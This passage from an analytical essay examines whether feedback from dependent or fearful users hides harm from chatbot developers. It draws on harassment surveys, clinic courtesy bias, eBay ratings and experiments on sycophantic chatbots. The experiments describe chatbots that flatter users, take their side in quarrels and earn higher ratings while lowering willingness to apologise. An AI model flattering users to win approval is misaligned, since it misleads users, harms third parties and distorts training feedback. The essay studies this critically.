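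Flattening of this kind would affect comparisons between answers, whereas leniency that raises both scores equally would not. Suppose an ordinary user scores a sound answer 1 point above a bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that user chooses the sound answer 73% of the time. If dependence shrinks the gap to a third of a point, roughly as it did for the generous offer, a dependent user chooses the sound answer only 58% of the time. The preference model would learn less from that user about which answers are good, even though the user doesn't prefer bad ones.

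The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The dependent students' support already averaged about 3.8 out of 5, which left less room for a good offer to raise it. Each student also saw only one offer, whereas a chatbot user who sees a sound answer and a bad one side by side may notice the difference however dependent they are.

A government also has discretion over how it treats the people who judge it, which a consumer chatbot does not. The cleaner won't get worse tax advice in retaliation for a thumbs-down. The benefits office is the closest counterpart to these experiments.

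### Fear of being found out

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, describe an experiment on fear at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors were treating workers. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its plants by phone, outside working hours. They asked workers whether, in the past year, their own line supervisor had done any of a list of things to them against their will. There were separate lists for threats, physical harassment such as hitting or slapping, and sexual harassment. Workers answered yes or no to each list as a whole, without having to say which act had occurred.

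The interviewers promised every worker confidentiality. In the version of the survey with direct questions, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment.

Other workers, chosen at random, answered the same questions under hard garbling. The interviewer explained that the system would record every "yes" as a yes but would also record some "no" answers as yes, so at least one in five recorded answers would be a yes whatever people said. If a worker's "yes" leaked, she could plausibly say that she had answered "no" and the system had changed it.

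Although no one can tell which individual answers are genuine, a simple formula recovers the overall rate. Let p be the share of workers who really answer yes, g the share of "no" answers that the system flips, and y the share of answers recorded as yes. The recorded yeses consist of the real ones plus the flipped ones:

y = p + (1 - p)g

Solving for p gives the estimator:

p = (y - g)/(1 - g)

If the system flips 20% of "no" answers and the records show 28% yes, then the share of workers who really answered yes is p = (0.28 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.10, or 10%. Only about 36% of the recorded yeses would be genuine, so a supervisor who saw the records would probably be wrong to conclude that any particular worker had complained about him. Garbling also makes answering "no" less protective, since a worker who does so still has a 20% chance of being recorded as a yes. In Boudreau and colleagues'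 model, both effects make a harassed worker more willing to report it.

The statistician Stanley Warner devised an early version of this method in 1965. In a typical form, respondents secretly roll a die and are told to say "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands on certain numbers. The protection depends on frightened people following this instruction, and they often say "no" when the roll requires a "yes". The fewer people who follow the instruction, the more incriminating each "yes" becomes. With hard garbling, the system itself flips some answers, so the noise is there even if every respondent says "no".

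Flipping answers at random also makes the results less precise. If 1,000 workers all said "no" and each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being flipped, the survey would record about 200 false yeses, give or take about 13. That variation is nearly as large as the 15 genuine reports that a rate of 1.5% would produce. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the problem by fixing the proportion in advance. They marked two of every ten consecutive responses to be recorded as "yes" whatever the worker said.

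### What garbling revealed

Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of threats by 45%. The first two percentages are so large partly because few workers in the comparison group reported such harassment (1.5% of that group is about six workers). The absolute increases, which are easier to trust, were between 4 and 5 percentage points for each of the three kinds. For physical and sexual harassment, they were several times larger than chance would readily explain.

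Boudreau and colleagues also asked workers who reported harassment under direct questioning whether they had already told the company through its internal channels. Pooling all versions of the survey allows a comparison of what the company would have learned in each way:

| Share of workers reporting | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the company's own channels | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
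| In answer to a direct question | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Under hard garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

The company's channels would have detected about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment that workers disclosed under garbling, and about a sixth of the physical harassment. Even the figures obtained with garbling are probably too low, since some workers may have stayed silent despite the protection.

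Fear also distorted the proportions of reported problems. Threats appeared 4.6 times as common as physical harassment under direct questioning, but only 2.4 times as common under hard garbling. A company that set its priorities by the direct answers would have badly underrated physical harassment, the more serious problem. If users of an AI service hold back their gravest complaints in the same way, a developer who scaled up every complaint by the same factor would still train on the wrong proportions.

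The experiment also tested two other ways to increase reporting. In some calls, the interviewers first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies. In others, they did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither change significantly increased reporting on average. Building rapport may have made women more likely to report sexual harassment and men less likely, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. There were also signs that the two measures worked better when combined with garbling, which can reassure only people who believe that the researchers really do it.

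Leaving out the supervisor's name may have achieved little, because the researchers had called on a number supplied by the company's personnel department and workers could reasonably doubt that they were anonymous. Chatbot users could have the same doubt when they send feedback from an account that holds their name, payment details and a year of conversations. If they are afraid, the company's promise to remove their name may not reassure them. So even if a test of anonymous feedback finds no increase in complaints, fear could still be keeping users from complaining.

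Boudreau and colleagues checked whether garbling worked for the intended reason, or whether workers were confused by the procedure or reassured by a script that told them it was safe to report. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Counting all of those workers' answers as "no" reduced the increases to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The researchers also asked everyone another sensitive question directly, about whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbling group was no more likely than the others to say yes, though it should have been if the script had simply made workers more trusting.

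The experiment compares reports only with other reports, and nobody checked them against an independent record of the harassment. The formula recovers how many workers meant to say yes, and the researchers assume that those workers were telling the truth. But making a "yes" less risky also makes it safer for a worker with a grudge to accuse someone falsely. Still, it seems unlikely that false accusations account for most of an increase this large.

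The study measured fear of exposure, and did not vary how much workers needed their jobs. They presumably feared retaliation because their livelihoods were precarious. Their situation closely resembles that of the benefits claimant, whose income also depends on the institution receiving the complaint. It resembles the cleaner's much less, because she has no supervisor to fear. At most, she might worry about losing a feature or a personality she likes, and it is an open question whether that worry is strong enough to silence anyone.

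The workers also knew what had happened to them and who had done it, whereas the cleaner has to work out that the tax advice was wrong before she can report it. Garbling can't reveal a harm that its victim hasn't noticed. It is also better suited to measuring how common a harm is than to correcting it. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article by the same researchers, points out that some of the supervisors linked to a recorded "yes" are innocent, so a firm could send them to a training seminar but would have to investigate before firing anyone. A chatbot company could use such a survey to estimate how often its product does harm, but would learn little about which answers to train against.

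### Paying people to leave social media

If dependence leads people to overrate a service, they should think less of it after a period without it. Economists have come close to testing this by paying people to stay off social media. The payment someone demands to give up a service is also a fairly direct measure of dependence.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They randomly assigned the 61% who asked for less than $102 either to deactivate for $102 or to carry on as usual. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better well-being. Weeks after they could return, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group and placed a lower value on it.

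Four weeks away from Facebook lowered people's valuation of it, but this doesn't prove that they had overvalued it before. Using Facebook is partly a habit, and a person who has lost the habit may sincerely need it less. People who accepted money to leave also have a reason to decide that leaving was wise, so cognitive dissonance could lower their valuation instead of raising it. About 80% said that deactivating had been good for them, but as a group they also became more likely than the control group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less.

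The $102 cut-off excluded the 39% of users who had asked for more. Some of them may have been bargaining, but the group probably included anyone who would have struggled without Facebook. The experiment therefore shows how a break changes the opinions of people who were willing to take one for $102 or less. A similar experiment with chatbots would have the same difficulty, and paying the most dependent users enough to leave would raise ethical problems if they relied on the chatbot for company or income.

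In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with a chance that the researchers would carry out the choice. If everyone else stayed on, students wanted to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. When the researchers proposed that students across their college leave together, the average student would instead have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

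These students gave such different answers without changing their minds or learning anything new. Each app was worth having as long as other students had it, but many would have preferred that nobody did. Someone who looked only at how much they used TikTok, or at the price they demanded to stop using it, would have concluded that they were glad it existed. A chatbot company that treats continued daily use as approval in an A/B test risks the same mistake, because most of the people around its test users keep using chatbots whichever version those users get.

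Chatbots should be less prone to this trap than social media apps, which become much less useful when friends leave. A chatbot can do the cleaner's invoices whether or not anyone she knows uses one. But competition can create a similar pressure. A student whose classmates all polish their essays with a chatbot may feel unable to stop using it, give its edits a thumbs-up every evening, and still wish the college would ban it for everyone.

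## Complaints and ratings from customers, patients and workers

In the 2017 National Customer Rage Study, 76% of American customers said they had complained to the company about the worst problem they had had with a product or service in the past year, according to the trade publication Retail TouchPoints. The rate is probably much lower for smaller problems, which people have less reason to complain about. Users also get nothing for giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, while a complaint to a shop can get the customer a refund or a repair.

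Even so, complaining often achieves little. In the 2017 survey, 21% of those who complained were completely satisfied with the company's response, and 40% were not satisfied at all. CCMC, the consultancy that runs the survey, reports in *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) that 77% of customers had a problem in the past year. It describes 43% of social media complaints as vanishing, presumably because no one answered them. The figure was 32% in 2022.

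A customer who has had that experience may stop complaining because it seems pointless. Other people keep quiet out of politeness or gratitude, or because they fear the provider will make them suffer for complaining. People who think complaining is pointless have no reason to mislead a researcher who asks about their experience, but politeness, gratitude and fear can distort what people tell a researcher too, especially if the provider might hear it. So if patients criticise a clinic more at home than on its premises, a sense of futility is unlikely to explain the difference.

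Dissatisfaction is a poor predictor of who complains. Halstead (1990), in *Variations in Consumer Postpurchase Responses*, noted that dissatisfaction typically explains only 15% of the variation in complaining, a correlation of about 0.39.

### Customers who can't easily leave

Andreasen (1985), in *Consumer responses to dissatisfaction in loose monopolies*, applied Hirschman's ideas about leaving and complaining to markets where customers could go elsewhere but find it hard. The cleaner's chatbot fits that description because rivals exist, but it holds all her records.

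In a study of American airlines, customers with fewer alternatives complained more. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman compared the number of tweets aimed at each major airline with its punctuality. People tweeted more when flights ran late, and the increase was larger where the airline operated a large share of the flights in a market.

This counts against the simple argument that captive customers stay quiet because they can't credibly threaten to leave. In the economists' model, complaints still work because customers might leave. An airline with little competition earns more from each customer, so it has more reason to placate one who might go, and customers complain because they expect a response. A chatbot subscriber might reason the same way, but a benefits claimant would not.

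The study is valuable because it measures bad service by punctuality, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, an airline's market share is a weak measure of how much any one passenger needs that airline. Late flights are also unusually easy to notice and to blame on the airline, and a public tweet may attract sympathy.

Patients of England's National Health Service have even fewer alternatives. In *A Pain to Complain* (2025), the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England reported that more than half of people who had received poor care took no action, and fewer than one in ten made a formal complaint. About a third doubted that the service would use a complaint to improve, and about a fifth feared that complaining would affect their treatment. The survey had no comparison group of patients who could easily go elsewhere, so it can't show how much of the failure to complain came from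 dependence.

### Asking patients at the clinic and at home

Health researchers have long worried about courtesy bias, the tendency of patients to rate a provider more favourably than they believe it deserves, out of politeness or gratitude. They test for it by comparing the answers of patients questioned at the clinic with those of patients questioned at home or by phone.

Sando, Ratcliffe and colleagues studied women who had given birth at a crowded hospital in Dar es Salaam (*The prevalence of disrespect and abuse during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania*, 2016). Kruk, Kujawski and colleagues studied eight rural facilities in Tanzania (*Disrespectful and abusive treatment during facility delivery in Tanzania*). Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues compared answers from women living in informal settlements in Nairobi and Lusaka (*Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys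 on person-centred maternity care*, 2025). Hameed, Ishaque and colleagues surveyed 2,807 family-planning clients in Pakistan (*Does courtesy bias affect how clients report on objective and subjective measures*, 2018).

| Study | What patients reported | At the clinic | At home or by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sando and colleagues | Any disrespect or abuse | 15% | 70% |
| Kruk and colleagues | Any disrespect or abuse | 19.5% | 28.2% |
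| Jiwani and colleagues, Nairobi | Quality of care, out of 100 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Jiwani and colleagues, Lusaka | Quality of care, out of 100 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| Hameed and colleagues, charity clinics | Staff met all four standards of personal treatment | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| Hameed and colleagues, outreach camps | Staff met all four standards of personal treatment | 16.0% | 76.3% |

Women in Dar es Salaam reported problems far more often when interviewed at home than at the hospital, and independent observation gave some evidence that the answers at home were closer to the truth. Nurse-midwives from outside the hospital watched 197 women through labour and delivery, and in 58% of cases they saw staff leave the woman uncovered while she gave birth. Of the women interviewed at home, 48% said staff had left them uncovered during delivery or an examination, compared with 0.9% of those interviewed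 at the hospital. At home, 28.6% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 1.2% at the hospital.

Fear and courtesy are only two of the possible explanations. The hospital interviews took place three to six hours after the birth, when many women were exhausted and relieved. The home interviews came four to six weeks later, after the women had had time to think. Only 64 women were interviewed at home. An observer had watched each of them in labour for hours, and they had already answered one set of questions about abuse. Either experience could have made them see their treatment differently. Sando and colleagues don't report how these 64 women had answered at the hospital, so the comparison is with the whole group of 1,914. The 70% figure is also uncertain, because the study's results give a count of 50 women out of 64, which is 78%.

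Kruk and colleagues interviewed a randomly selected subset of the women again five to ten weeks after the birth, which allows a better comparison. The share of women who reported abuse was about nine percentage points higher than in the interviews at the clinic. The clinic interviews alone would have missed nearly a third of the abuse that women later reported.

In Lusaka, both groups answered one to two weeks after the birth, one at a clinic and the other by phone, so exhaustion and hindsight should have affected them equally. Their scores were almost identical, which suggests that timing explains part of the gap in Tanzania. In Nairobi, where the clinic interviews took place at discharge, the scores were also close. Each city's sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about four points.

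Earlier Kenyan studies that used the same scale did find lower scores away from the clinic. Jiwani and colleagues point out that those studies adjusted for fewer differences between the groups. But Jiwani and colleagues may have missed some of the women's fear, because they recruited every woman in person at a health facility, including those they later phoned. A woman who was afraid of the staff may not have felt much safer on the phone. The garment workers in Bangladesh had a similar reason to doubt they were anonymous.

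An average score can also hide changes in the most serious reports, because the scale combines 30 questions on topics such as communication and support during labour. In Nairobi, 2.7% of the women reached by phone reported physical abuse, compared with none of the 112 interviewed at the clinic. That difference could easily be due to chance, and in Lusaka reports of physical abuse were slightly more common at the clinic.

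### When patients won't be coming back

None of these teams measured how much each patient needed the clinic, but the Pakistani results allow a rough comparison. People who use a fixed clinic may well need the same staff again. Clients at the outreach camps were unlikely to meet the team again, because the camps were temporary and most clients came for sterilisation. Hameed and colleagues suggest that these clients worried less about their future care and so felt freer to criticise.

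That would fit the idea that dependence keeps people from complaining, but it can't explain the whole result. People with nothing to fear should give the same answers at the camp as at home, yet camp clients reported much worse treatment when interviewed at the camp. The researchers offer other reasons. A camp typically handled about 40 clients in six to eight hours, and an anaesthetic may have left some unable to remember, straight after the operation, what staff had told them. The samples were also small, with about 160 clients in each group. When asked about satisfaction instead of specific events, camp clients were no more critical at the camp than at home.

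At the fixed clinics, the results were closer to what would be expected if courtesy or fear discouraged criticism. At the charity's own clinics, the odds of a better report on personal treatment were about twice as high in interviews on the premises as in interviews at home. At small franchised clinics, mostly in villages, clients reported more satisfaction when interviewed on site, but described their personal treatment similarly in both places. Many of them probably knew the provider as a neighbour, so going home may not have made criticism easier.

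### Politeness or poor information

If patients gave favourable answers mainly out of politeness, this should most affect their ratings of the staff's manner. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service*, a study at an Asian hospital, found some sign of this. Patients gave lower ratings by phone than on site for the staff's manner and explanations, but higher ratings for how long they had waited for an appointment.

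Other evidence suggests that patients' accounts are limited by what they knew or remembered. *Comparability of family planning quality of care measurement tools*, a systematic review, compared clients' accounts with those of observers who had watched the same kind of consultation. In one study, clients and observers agreed closely about privacy and respect, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In another, they differed by about 60 percentage points on whether staff had told the client about side effects. Politeness is a poor explanation for this pattern, because clients who wanted to flatter the staff would surely have exaggerated how respectful they were first.

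Mystery clients, trained researchers who pose as ordinary patients and record what happens, avoid some of these problems because they have no loyalty to the staff and don't need further care. Tumlinson, Speizer and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Standard Measures of Family Planning Service Quality*, used the method at 19 facilities in Kisumu, Kenya. Real clients often said in interviews that staff had done things the mystery clients found they had omitted. But interviews with the staff and reports by trained observers had the same weakness. The observers had no reason to be grateful or afraid, so courtesy can't account for all the errors. Staff may have behaved better when they knew someone was watching.

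Favourable answers can also be accurate. For *Challenging the Courtesy Bias Interpretation of Favorable Clients’ Perceptions*, León, Lundgren and colleagues (2007) sent mystery clients to government clinics in three countries. Those in Peru and Rwanda found the staff very courteous, while staff in India were less courteous when the client chose the pill. High ratings for manner in Peru therefore need no special explanation, but they are weak evidence that the medical advice was good. A World Bank blog post about research in Nigeria reports high satisfaction with health facilities regardless of their objective quality. Similarly, the cleaner could judge the chatbot's tone but not its tax advice.

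In care homes, dependence and fear are hard to separate, because residents may need the people they would complain about to wash them, feed them and bring their medicine. In *They Make You Pay*, written for the Long Term Care Community Coalition, an American advocacy group, the gerontologist Eilon Caspi used nursing-home inspection reports to describe residents' fear of retaliation. These residents know what happened and whom to blame, so confusion and lowered expectations don't explain their reluctance to complain. But inspectors can record only the fears that someone eventually voices, so the cases can't show what share of residents stay silent, or whether those who need the most care are the least likely to speak.

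### Ratings that invite retaliation

Online marketplaces have far better data on customers who leave no feedback, because they record every sale whether or not anyone rates it. On eBay in 2002, buyers and sellers rated each other in public, and a buyer who posted a negative rating could get one in return. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, analysed 51,062 auctions of rare coins. Buyers rated 68% of the auctions, and 99% of those ratings were positive.

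To estimate how many buyers were really satisfied, Dellarocas and Wood used the auctions in which one or both sides said nothing. A simplified calculation from their counts shows why this is informative. Suppose that everyone was satisfied, and that buyers and sellers decided independently whether to post a rating. Both posted a positive rating in 28,916 auctions, only the buyer did in 5,318, and only the seller did in 10,220. The number in which neither posted should then be

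5,318 × 10,220 / 28,916 ≈ 1,880

In fact, neither side posted in 6,026 auctions, more than three times as many. Buyers and sellers tended to stay silent about the same auctions, possibly because a disappointing sale left both unwilling to comment.

The full model also accounts for people who post a rating because the other party has just posted one. It estimates that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. By this estimate, about one buyer in five was at least mildly dissatisfied, while only one rating in a hundred was negative or neutral.

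These estimates depend on the assumption that traders either rate honestly or stay silent. The model overestimates satisfaction if some unhappy buyers politely posted positive ratings, and underestimates it if some pairs of traders stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the sale. Some dissatisfied buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked, so dissatisfaction doesn't always mean that the seller did anything wrong. The method requires comparing how often each side stays silent, so a chatbot company couldn't copy it, because the chatbot doesn't rate its users.

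The missing reports were mostly about minor problems. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, satisfied buyers left one 68% of the time, while mildly dissatisfied buyers, such as those who found their coins a little disappointing, did so only 2.6% of the time. For very dissatisfied buyers, such as those who never received their coins, the estimate was 79%, with a margin of error from 52% to 97%. If chatbot users behave the same way, a company will hear about very bad answers but miss most of the mediocre ones, even from users who don't depend on the chatbot.

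### Fear and courtesy on the same site

Buyers had some reason to worry about retaliation. Of the 129 who posted a negative rating before the seller had rated them, 31 got a negative rating in return. Some of those 31 buyers may have deserved it, but a buyer who expected the same response could avoid the risk by not leaving a rating.

Each side could rate only once, so a seller who had already posted a positive rating could no longer retaliate. Buyers who'd had a very bad experience then reported it at about 2.5 times the earlier rate, which suggests that some had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. Mildly dissatisfied buyers reported theirs at only about a third of the earlier rate, apparently out of courtesy to a seller who had rated them well.

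Buyers were also much more willing to report a bad experience with a seller who already had negative ratings. Earlier complaints may reassure a buyer that the seller is at fault, or make another complaint seem less risky. A chatbot user normally has to decide whether to complain without seeing other people's thumbs-downs.

eBay later reduced the scope for retaliation. From May 2007, as Lambertz, Spagnolo and Stahl describe, buyers could leave additional ratings, which the site showed to sellers only as averages. In 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Many buyers with serious problems still posted nothing negative. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011 only 0.39% of 44 million American transactions drew negative feedback, although 1% led to a formal dispute. Even if every negative rating came from a disputed sale,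 at least 61% of disputes had none.

Digitopoly attributes the shortage of negative ratings to the risk that a seller could still harass or sue the buyer. Another likely reason is that a dispute could get the buyer's money back, while a rating mostly helped strangers. A company that offers compensation may therefore learn more about harm from requests for it than from ratings.

Airbnb tested the effect of retaliation directly by comparing reviews that appeared immediately with reviews that stayed hidden until both guest and host had written one (Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz, *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, 2021). Hiding reviews this way reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favours, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written. The change did not reduce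 adverse selection, in which bad hosts and guests attract business because others can't identify them beforehand.

Distorted ratings can still be useful for ranking sellers. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay's records and estimated that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood. If buyers are about equally reluctant to criticise every seller, the worst sellers will still get the most complaints. A chatbot company could compare two versions in the same way, unless one of them made users more dependent.

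### People paid to judge an AI system

Many paid raters depend heavily on the client for income, even though they don't depend on the chatbot. On some crowdwork platforms, a client can refuse to pay for work it considers wrong, and a worker with too many rejections loses access to other tasks. A rater who thinks the guidelines favour a harmful answer therefore has to weigh that judgement against the risk of not being paid.

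Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied this kind of work on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They concluded that poor conditions and economic dependence made workers obey instructions that reflected the client's view of the world. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang, 2020), based on fieldwork at companies that label images, had similarly found that workers generally deferred to the categories that clients and managers had chosen.

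If the guidelines for comparing chatbot answers reward reassurance, a rater may choose the reassuring answer even while believing it will lead some users into trouble. The preference model then learns the client's assumption that reassurance is better, and the rater's choice looks like independent support for it.

Clients are also paying for consistency. Raters who ignored the guidelines whenever they disagreed would produce data that was hard to use, and some of their objections would be mistaken. The harm comes when a rater notices something the guidelines missed and cannot safely say so. Neither study measured how often that happens, or tested whether workers with secure incomes would have given different labels. Both relied on interviews, documents and observation.

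In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli and others launched in 2024, labellers and content moderators investigate their own workplaces. Their accounts can reveal pressures that a client's quality checks would miss. But the people who volunteer are not a random sample of raters, and their accounts don't show how many preference judgements those pressures changed.

Like the benefits claimant, employees whose company has told them to use a chatbot can't switch to another product if it's bad. But they face a different risk when they complain, because if their manager chose the chatbot, a complaint about it may also sound like a complaint about the manager.

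Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. Rating a workplace chatbot may be different from speaking to a boss. An employee may feel safer clicking a thumbs-down, or may suspect that the employer can see who clicked it.

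Depending on a job could also make someone's feedback on a chatbot harsher. An employee has a reason to overlook the chatbot's mistakes if they expect it to help them meet their targets, but a reason to report every mistake if they expect it to replace them. The 2003 interviews can't show which motive would be stronger, because none of the employees interviewed had to judge a tool that might take over their work.

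## Experiments with people using chatbots

In several randomised experiments, people preferred chatbots that did them no measurable good, or that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. These results partly support the claim that user feedback can hide harm. They don't show that dependence is the cause, because the researchers varied how the chatbot behaved, not how much people depended on it.

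### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. Two experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four disputes in which the strangers had blamed the writer but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Each participant imagined being the writer and read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or sided with the strangers. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

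In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting the version that treated the behaviour as justified.

| Outcome | Vignettes, warm or machine-like tone | Vignettes, reply labelled human or AI | Live chat |
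|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -1.34 | -1.04 | -0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the agreeing version made people feel about 25% more in the right, about 10% less willing to make amends, and 13% more inclined to use it again. In the vignette experiments, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

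Participants rated a reply higher when they thought a person had written it, but neither the authorship label nor a warm tone changed how much the reply swayed them. Many people described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't notice that it was taking their side, which they would have to do before they could complain about it.

These effects did not require dependence on the chatbot. Participants used it once, for a small payment, and lost nothing if they never used it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to their intention to return, which people can have towards any product they like. Participants' preference for the agreeing version did not detectably vary with how much they already used AI, although frequent use is a poor measure of dependence. The experiments measured a liking for agreeable answers, which is strong enough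 to distort a preference model even when every rater is free to stop using the chatbot.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to see the user's choices as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have rated it lower because it attacked them, in which case the gap in ratings overstates how much they like flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as unspoken agreement.

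*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In one, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, a model wrote each reply and a second pass removed any validating language. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel valued. Ratings of the practical advice did not detectably differ. So people like agreement for itself, even when the alternative is neutral rather than critical.

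The longest of the five studies followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. A control group used no chatbot. Everyone else had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of a chatbot, on topics where the person was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot, and how inclined to take it to close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

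The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people by the end (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling easily understood by a chatbot makes friends and family seem worse by comparison. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. The explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation, since the researchers randomised which chatbot participants used, not how understood they felt. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so it deserves less weight than the shift in advice-seeking.

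A loss of 0.19 points is too small for any one person to notice or trace to a chatbot, so it shows up only in the averages of large groups. The same participants kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group rated theirs, and said they felt better afterwards. An A/B test that relied on ratings would have favoured the sycophantic version throughout the three weeks, and even a safe and convenient complaint system would not have recorded the loss.

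In the last study, 500 people tried all three unlabeled versions in random order, for three turns each, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective.

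The published test statistic implies that the other two versions split the remaining choices fairly evenly. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these choices, users would choose the sycophantic version over either of the others about 70% of the time in a one-on-one comparison. In the earlier example, 52% was enough to tip the trained model. Here too, the preference did not require anyone to depend on the chatbot.

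A company could ask users which answer was most useful instead of which one they would like to continue with. That might help a little, but not reliably, because participants in the three-week study also rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful.

### Whether a missing apology is a harm

Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to apologise as harmful. This is fairly convincing for the vignettes, because the strangers on Reddit thought the writer was wrong even after reading the writer's own account, which presumably favoured the writer.

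The live chats are harder to judge, because nobody independent decided who had been at fault. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, which involved relationship boundaries, interfering in someone's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. The critical chatbot condemned the user whatever the story was, yet some participants must have had little to apologise for. For example, someone who had stopped lending money to a friend who never repaid it might have left the critical chatbot feeling guilty for no good reason. The agreeing chatbot would have served that person better. The measure of repair also counted agreement that "I should change certain aspects of myself", which isn't always a healthy conclusion.

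A further study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, gives some reason for doubt. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who had used the neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's side. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two results can both be true. But part of the effect in the live chats seems likely to have come from the critical chatbot pushing people to apologize.

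Tappin raises the different objection that most people would otherwise have talked to a friend or spouse, who might have taken their side even more readily. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots were more affirming than people, but those people were mostly strangers on the internet and advice columnists. This is a good objection to the claim that chatbots are making society less apologetic. It matters less for training, because a company choosing between two versions of its own chatbot needs to know which does more harm.

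When a user owes someone an apology and doesn't give it, the harm falls first on the other person. Suppose the cleaner quarrels with her sister, and the chatbot tells her she was right. She gives the response a thumbs-up and doesn't call her sister. If the cleaner was wrong, her sister has lost an apology and perhaps a relationship, but she can't rate the response because she isn't the user. The cleaner may eventually lose the relationship too, though she might never connect that with the chatbot. Ending her dependence would not fix this, because even a completely independent and honest user rates their own experience. The company would have to get the sister's side from somewhere else.

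People also don't always do what they intend to. Nobody checked whether participants in the live chats later apologised, or whether the other person wanted an apology.

### A month with the same chatbot

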